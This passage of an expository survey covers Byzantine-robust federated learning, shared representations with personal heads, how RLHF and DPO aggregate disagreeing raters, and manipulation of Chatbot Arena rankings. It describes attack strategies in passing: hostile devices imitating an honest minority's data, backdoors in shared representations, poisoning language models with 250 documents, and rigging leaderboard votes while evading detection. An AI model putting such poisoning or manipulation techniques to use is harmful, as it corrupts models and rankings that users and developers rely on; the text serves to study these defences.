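This is the familiar limit of one half when B = 0, and it falls to a third when B² = 1 and a tenth when B² = 8.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose 100 phones train a keyboard and 10 of them are Byzantine. Of the 90 honest phones, 10 belong to people who write in Basque. On the parameters that matter only for Basque, those 10 phones have gradient g and the other 80 honest phones have gradient zero. The honest average is g/9, and the average squared difference from it is 8g²/81, which is 8 times the square of the average. So B² is 8 and the tolerance is one tenth.

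The ten Byzantine phones can now pretend to write a different kind of Basque. The server gets conflicting information about Basque from two groups of ten phones and none from the other 80, so it can't tell which group is honest. In general, if a share p of honest sources has any data on a question, B² is (1 − p)/p. To create this ambiguity, the attackers need only match the number of honest sources that have such data, which happens when ε = p(1 − ε), or ε = 1/(2 + B²).

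Below the limit, some error is still unavoidable. For losses with a minimum curvature of μ, Allouah and colleagues show that the excess loss can be at least

(1/(8μ)) · εG²/(1 − (2 + B²)ε).

With ε = 0.1 and G = μ = 1, this bound is 0.016 for B = 0 and 0.125 for B² = 7, and it grows without limit as B² approaches 8. A robust version of gradient descent has a guarantee of the same order, so the bound is close to what methods can achieve. This result allows much larger values of B² than the earlier condition, which at ε = 0.1 would require B² below 0.17 even if c were 1.

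B is hard to know for a real network of phones. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest curvature of any source's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L_max/μ is 50, B² is 99 and the resulting tolerance is about 1%. The true tolerance may be higher, because this formula can overestimate B. In a regression test with 7 honest and 3 Byzantine sources, where each honest source held a single data point, a robust method still trained successfully under four known attacks.

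### Regression with enough data

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) give B a more concrete meaning in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. They start from a model of the data instead of assuming values for G and B. In their model for linear regression, source i has its own true slopes θᵢ, and every source's inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale.

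All honest losses then have the same curvature. Apart from sampling noise, the gradient of source i is 2(θ − θᵢ), so the difference between two sources' gradients is 2(θⱼ − θᵢ) and doesn't depend on θ. Only sampling noise contributes to B, and B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each source uses per round. With large enough samples, the result covers any Byzantine share below one half.

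But the error doesn't go to zero. Larger samples remove the effect of B but not that of G, which leaves a term of roughly ε times the average squared difference between the honest sources' slopes, as the two-world argument implies.

The assumptions exclude much of what makes learning from phones difficult. The difference between diner A's wide range of dishes and diner B's narrow one already violates the condition on inputs, as do phones with no Basque text. The assumptions also require every source to draw new data in every round.

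The required sample can also be very large. The bound requires τ to exceed the product of a constant, (R² + 1)² and a logarithm, where R is the greatest possible length of an input vector. With d uncorrelated features of variance 1, R² is at least d. For 100 features, 100 honest sources, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, each source needs about 200,000 fresh examples per round, multiplied by the unknown constant. The result helps explain why some regression problems tolerate a larger fraction of Byzantine sources than 1/(2 + B²) seemed to allow, but a keyboard developer can't conclude from it that their own problem does.

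### A shared representation with personal heads

The slopes in that model differ, but everyone still has to use the same θ. An alternative is to share only the part of the model on which people agree. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, divide a network in two. All sources share a representation, which turns an input into a list of features, and each source has its own head, a linear rule that turns the features into a prediction. In every round,

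1. each source fits its own head to its own data, using the current representation,
2. it uses separate data to compute how the representation should change, and
3. the server combines these changes with a robust rule and updates the representation.

In the diners' case, the representation could describe how spicy a dish is, and each head could contain one diner's slope. The two diners can then share a representation even though one likes spice and the other doesn't.

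The main theorem has no error term for lasting differences between honest sources. The errors it does include shrink with more rounds or more data per source. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the theorem assumes that a common representation with personal heads fits every honest source, apart from noise. It also assumes that each source fits its head exactly, that the Byzantine share is small enough, and that training starts close to the right representation, which is hard to verify for a large network.

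The experiments on photographs and handwritten characters used 50 honest and 5 Byzantine sources per round. The table shows accuracy under the copying attack with a version of Krum that first averages each update with its nearest neighbours.

| Data | One shared model | Shared representation, personal heads |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 46.4% | 88.5% |
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 70.3% | 92.4% |

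The gain on photographs is less impressive than it looks. Each source held pictures of only two classes and was tested on the same two. A personal head therefore chose between two answers, where guessing gives 50%, while the shared model chose among ten. The gain of 22 points on handwritten characters is better evidence because each source was a real writer. On exam scores from 139 schools, with 20 honest and 5 Byzantine sources per round, the same comparison under the copying attack showed a much smaller improvement, with squared error falling from 0.653 to 0.630.

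### Are realistic attacks weak?

Attackers made up 20% of the sources in the copying experiments on digits. In the experiments on personal heads, attackers made up 9% of the sources for photographs and handwritten characters and 20% for exam scores. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that shares this large are unrealistic for deployed systems, and that attacks on those systems are weak at the shares an attacker could plausibly reach.

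The arithmetic supports them for a very large network of phones. Suppose 1,000 of a million participating phones are hostile, and the server samples 1,000 phones at random each round. A round contains one hostile phone on average, and the chance that it contains ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. If the server clips every update to a length τ, one hostile phone can move the average by at most 2τ/1,000. At ε = 0.1%, the unavoidable error in the two-world example is also a tenth of what it is at 10%.

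This conclusion may not extend to every system, though. An attacker can register fake phones instead of breaking into real ones, and would need about 111,000 of them to reach 10% of a network with a million honest phones, so the protection depends on how hard it is to enrol. Some federations are also small. If 20 hospitals train a model together, a single faulty one makes up 5% of the federation.

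The argument is also limited to overall accuracy, as is the work of Karimireddy and colleagues, who describe backdoors in federated learning as an open problem. An attack on rare inputs can succeed without visibly lowering average quality, as with the language models that were compromised with only 250 poisoned documents.

If only one honest phone in 1,000 has any data in some language, B² is 999 and Allouah and colleagues' worst-case tolerance for hostile phones is about 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million. That many hostile phones would hardly affect most users, but they would be as numerous as the people who write in that language. They could therefore harm that minority much more, and a test of average accuracy would miss the damage.

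Some systems use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so the ordinary versions of Krum and the medians can't be used. Others have every phone clip its update and add random noise to protect privacy. Clipping also limits attackers, but the noise makes honest updates look more different. Two honest updates clipped to a length of 1 have a squared distance of at most 4. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million parameters increases the expected squared distance between them by 200.

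Islamov and colleagues combine both kinds of protection and prove that training works under weaker assumptions than before. Their guarantee still contains a term for differences between honest sources, and they note that assuming a limit on such differences has become standard in this field. Their experiments, like many others in this literature, use handwritten digits. The 2026 experiments use photographs, characters and exam scores, but they also simulate their attackers. Simulated attacks are decent evidence about which rule fails under which attack, but weak evidence about how often anyone attacks a deployed system, or with how many devices.

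### Training runs among strangers

In some open training projects, strangers contribute computing power instead of private data. In 2025, for example, the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters, and let anyone contribute computers. The contributors' computers generated answers with the current model, and training nodes used these answers to improve it. The company checked that untrusted contributors had produced their answers with the right model.

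Such checks are possible because the organizer knows what the right computation is. Karimireddy and colleagues note that differences between sources are a solvable problem if the server has the whole training set, and they give volunteer computing as an example. The server can assign the same batch to two machines, or repeat some of the work itself. If it rechecks a random 5% of contributions, someone who submits 50 false ones gets caught with a probability of

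1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a check has to allow small deviations, and a careful attacker could try to stay within them. The checker is still in a much better position than a server that receives an odd update from a phone. The server can't repeat the calculation without the phone's data, and even a correct calculation wouldn't prove that the data are genuine. A successful open run therefore shows that strangers can contribute useful computation, but it isn't evidence that a server can safely learn from their private data.

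### What separate models gain and lose

A source that trains alone avoids the two-world problem. Nobody else can attack its model, and an unusual person gets a model that suits them instead of one that treats them as an outlier. However, the model has only that source's data to learn from.

Suppose people's true means vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each data point has noise with the same standard deviation. A person with m points can use their own average alone or combine it with the shared average. The source-level formula from earlier combines them by giving the person's own average a weight of m/(m + 1). The table assumes the shared average is exact unless attackers move it by 0.17, the unavoidable error for ε = 10%.

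| Points per person | Typical error, own data only | Typical error, combined | Shift in the combined estimate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Someone with one data point gains a lot from the others' data, even under attack, while someone with 100 points gains almost nothing, and an attack can do them little harm. If people differed less, collaboration would remain useful to those with more data of their own. With a standard deviation of 0.1 between people, even someone with 100 points would give their own data a weight of only one half.

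A keyboard model or an image classifier has to learn far more than one number, and no single phone holds enough text to learn a language from scratch. Training a completely separate model for each person is therefore rarely an option for large networks. A more practical compromise is to share a representation and give each person their own head, but an attacker can still try to poison the shared part. If a backdoor makes the representation produce misleading features for some trigger, it can affect even people whose heads were trained only on honest data.

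Personal models also don't solve the participation gap. A new user has no data for fitting a head, so the developer must choose a default, which brings back the question of whose data should count. Personal models are also harder to test. A developer can look for problems in one shared model before release, but with a million personal heads, many faults will be visible only to the person using the faulty head.

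## From 2022: one reward model for people who disagree

Personal models are hard to train and test, so most chatbots use one set of parameters for all their users, even though those users disagree about what a good answer is. Developers usually decide what counts as good by asking raters to compare answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), spread widely after OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF has three steps.

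1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score, to these choices.
3. The developer tunes the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

The second step usually relies on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the score of answer A, then

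P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This assumes a model class in which everyone shares a single scale of value and raters choose differently only by chance. Unlike the annotators who labelled pictures, people comparing two jokes may have no right answer to find.

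### A majority prefers A, but B wins

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and 45% rank them B over C over A. They compare all pairs equally often and always follow their ranking. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0, B 0.53 and C −0.99.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% choose A | 37% choose A |
| A against C | 55% choose A | 73% choose A |
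| B against C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

The fitted reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B. More raters would not change this, because maximum likelihood only finds the closest model in a class that doesn't contain the true model.

The scores follow the order of the average win rates, which are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. An answer's average win rate is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative, and is called its Borda count, after a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with unlimited, evenly spread comparisons, the fitted scores always rank answers by Borda count, however the raters differ. At the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more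 actual wins.

B may be the right choice. If everyone values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last at 0, the average values equal the Borda counts and B is best. But if the 55% value B at only 0.1, the average is 0.55 for A and 0.505 for B, so A is best. The rankings are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

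Their own example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from an answer that mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but the answer loses 80% of its comparisons with answers that omit the grant, so tuning makes the chatbot mention it less.

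The winner can also depend on which answers the developer collects. If C makes up less than a tenth of the answers, and A and B are equally common, the same raters put A first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four possible replies. The reply with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. A modest change in how often each reply appeared changed the Borda winner. They selected this question for illustration and had to assume a model to estimate the values, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

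### How much value the fit can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, which is the highest average value users could get divided by the average value they get from the method in question. In their model, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's valuation and β measures how consistently people choose.

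Inconsistent choices are useful here. People make more mistakes when two answers are almost equally good, so the mistakes reveal something about how strongly they feel. However, they don't reveal enough. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of users value one unusual answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the unusual answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The unusual answer then wins

0.2 · σ(5) + 0.8 · σ(−0.5) = 0.50

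of its comparisons, and every other pair also splits evenly. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses. Yet the unusual answer has an average value of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. With many answers to choose from, any method will probably miss the unusual one and lose 60% of the achievable value.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

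(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

For the Borda count, they can only prove that the distortion is at most the square of this.

| β | Chance of preferring an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Proven limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true worst case for the Borda count may be lower than the value in the last column, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the best possible.

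RLHF can do much worse once the penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original. Suppose raters mostly compare answers with a third one, C, that the original model almost never produces. Almost everyone slightly prefers A to B, but both usually lose to C. If a tiny minority loves B, B can lose to C slightly less often than A does, and so get a higher score. The penalty stops the tuned model from switching to C, so it produces B. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether this can happen when raters compare answers that are typical of the original model.

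All these figures are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't estimate what a deployed chatbot loses. Distortion also averages over users, so it can be low even when one group is served badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion for separate groups.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. It treats

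λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))

as the score of answer y, where π(y) is the probability that the tuned model produces y, π₀(y) is the original model's probability, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO ranks answers by their Borda count too, so it has the same trouble with raters who disagree.

The assumption of a known model class can also fail when all raters agree. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that DPO's derivation assumes a model that can give any probability to any answer. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so there may be no parameter setting that matches the true scores.

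In the paper's example, three answers have true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and produces the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ is 0, so each answer has a probability of a third and the average score is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ, because the first usually wins. This also makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. With λ = 1, its probability falls from 33% to 9% and the average score falls to about 1.85. Tuning on an accurate reward model would have lowered θ and raised the average score.

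The example is deliberately tiny, and a network with billions of parameters is much less constrained, so Gopalan and colleagues also tested their fix, AuxDPO, on real models. It adds an adjustable number for each training answer to account for the part of the score that the network cannot express. They tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25% before tuning, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. However, the models were small by current standards, and AuxDPO does not address disagreement between raters.

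### How much people disagree

The damage from a single score depends on how much raters differ. In nationally representative surveys in five countries, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found a wide range of preferences within every country. The language models it tested were much more alike. In English, nearly all favoured secular answers that emphasized self-expression, and Hindi was the only language in which some moved towards traditional ones. Using one reward model for everyone could cause this uniformity, but so could similar training text.

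People who share a language and much of their culture can still disagree completely. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) asked native Arabic raters to score the cultural appropriateness of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5. The raters' working times showed no sign of carelessness, so it would be a mistake to treat these ratings as faulty data. Because these were the most disputed answers in the set, they don't show how common such disagreement is.

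*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) notes that when people disagree, individual tastes may matter more in some datasets than the demographic traits developers can record, such as age, sex or nationality. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, also criticize methods that treat each group as uniform. Their method uses a language model to generate several perspectives within each group and combines these into an estimate of how opinions are distributed in a population. On two collections of questions, the estimates were 8% to 26% closer to the real distributions than those of an earlier method. Counting all groups equally worked better overall than weighting them, partly because the estimates were worse for groups with larger weights.

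### Alternatives and their costs

One alternative is to give each answer a distribution of scores. In the simplest version that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)).

A large s indicates that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different criteria. A second version outputs a probability for each score in a fixed list.

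They tested both on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models had no information about which instruction a rater had followed. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last two rows of the table use the version with a list of scores.

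| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers used it cautiously, judging each answer by the score it would get from its harshest critics. They tested only reward models, not chatbots tuned with them. Caution also has a drawback that the table doesn't measure. Information about the Pell Grant is a disputed answer, so a cautious rule would avoid it even more firmly than the Borda count does, and students who need that information would miss out.

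Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of raters. This works best if the developer knows who made each comparison and has enough data from every group, and it requires more training and storage. A developer who wants a single chatbot must then combine the scores. For fairness, the developer could maximize the score of the worst-off group, but comparisons can't identify that group because they don't fix the zero point of anyone's scale. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing any prediction about what people would choose. Shirali and colleagues therefore favour averaging the scores.

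They also looked for ways to reach that average without separate reward models. Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of rater judges every pair of answers, an exact method exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no exact method of this direct kind can use the other pairs. If ten types each chose at random, they would all agree on about one pair in 500.

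A developer can also choose a voting rule openly instead of getting the Borda count by default. One such rule, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in a direct comparison. If the tuned model has to stay close to the original, the method searches only among mixes that do. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the best possible guarantee in the table above, whichever answers the raters compared. However, it needs a win rate for every pair of answers instead of one score per answer, and finding the mix means solving a game between two copies of the model.

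This rule has a better worst-case guarantee, but it can do worse in an ordinary case. In the example with three answers, it always chooses A, which gives 45% of people their last choice. If people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, the average value of A is 0.55, compared with 0.725 for B.

### When one score is good enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give the best defence of the usual method. Suppose each person values an answer at the population's average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Under mild conditions, the fitted scores then rank answers by their average value. This assumption describes slips and passing moods fairly well, but it is a poor description of a set in which only some answers divide people.

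Disagreement also has to be fairly large to change the winner. If a share p of raters ranks A over B over C and the rest rank B over C over A, the Borda count is p for A and 1 − p/2 for B. The fit therefore favours B over the majority's choice, A, only if p is between a half and two thirds. A single score is probably fine for code that either runs or doesn't. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a single policy may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than personal taste. The case for a single score is much weaker for religion, politics and humour. Raters can disagree widely on these topics even when the average rate of agreement is high, because easy questions can make up most of a dataset.

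### Votes on public leaderboards

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the three-answer example, the 55% who prefer A could pretend to like B least. B's average win rate would then fall from 0.725 to 0.45, C's would rise to 0.50, and A would win with 0.55. Paid raters rarely care enough to do this, but voters on a public leaderboard may.

The best-known one is Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores, so the results also apply to it. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, since the ranking can depend on which models are paired.

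Close contests make such rankings fragile even if every vote is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Removing the same number at random would rarely do so, and the result mainly shows that the leading models were almost tied. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, were much more robust. Replacing human voters with AI judges made no consistent difference to robustness.

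Two studies from January 2025 ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes to estimate how many dishonest votes it would take to change a model's rank on a leaderboard. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes (less than 0.2% of the total), depending on how close its neighbours were and how many votes they already had. For five models near the bottom, it took 126 to 259 votes.

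The researchers warned Chatbot Arena in August and September 2024. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how often people could vote and checks for suspicious users, and it discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. By January 2025 it was adding logins and more tests to tell people from programs. It said then that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* concludes that such measures can make manipulation much more expensive but can't rule it out, since someone with enough money could hire real people to vote. Logins may also change who votes, and so whose preferences the ranking reflects.

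The study also proposes comparing each person's votes with those of typical users. In simulations, this caught careless manipulators but missed those who copied the public ranking whenever their own model wasn't involved. Publishing slightly altered scores would help catch them but would make the leaderboard less accurate. The test assumes that honest voters have similar preferences, so someone with unusual but sincere tastes may look like a manipulator and lose their vote.
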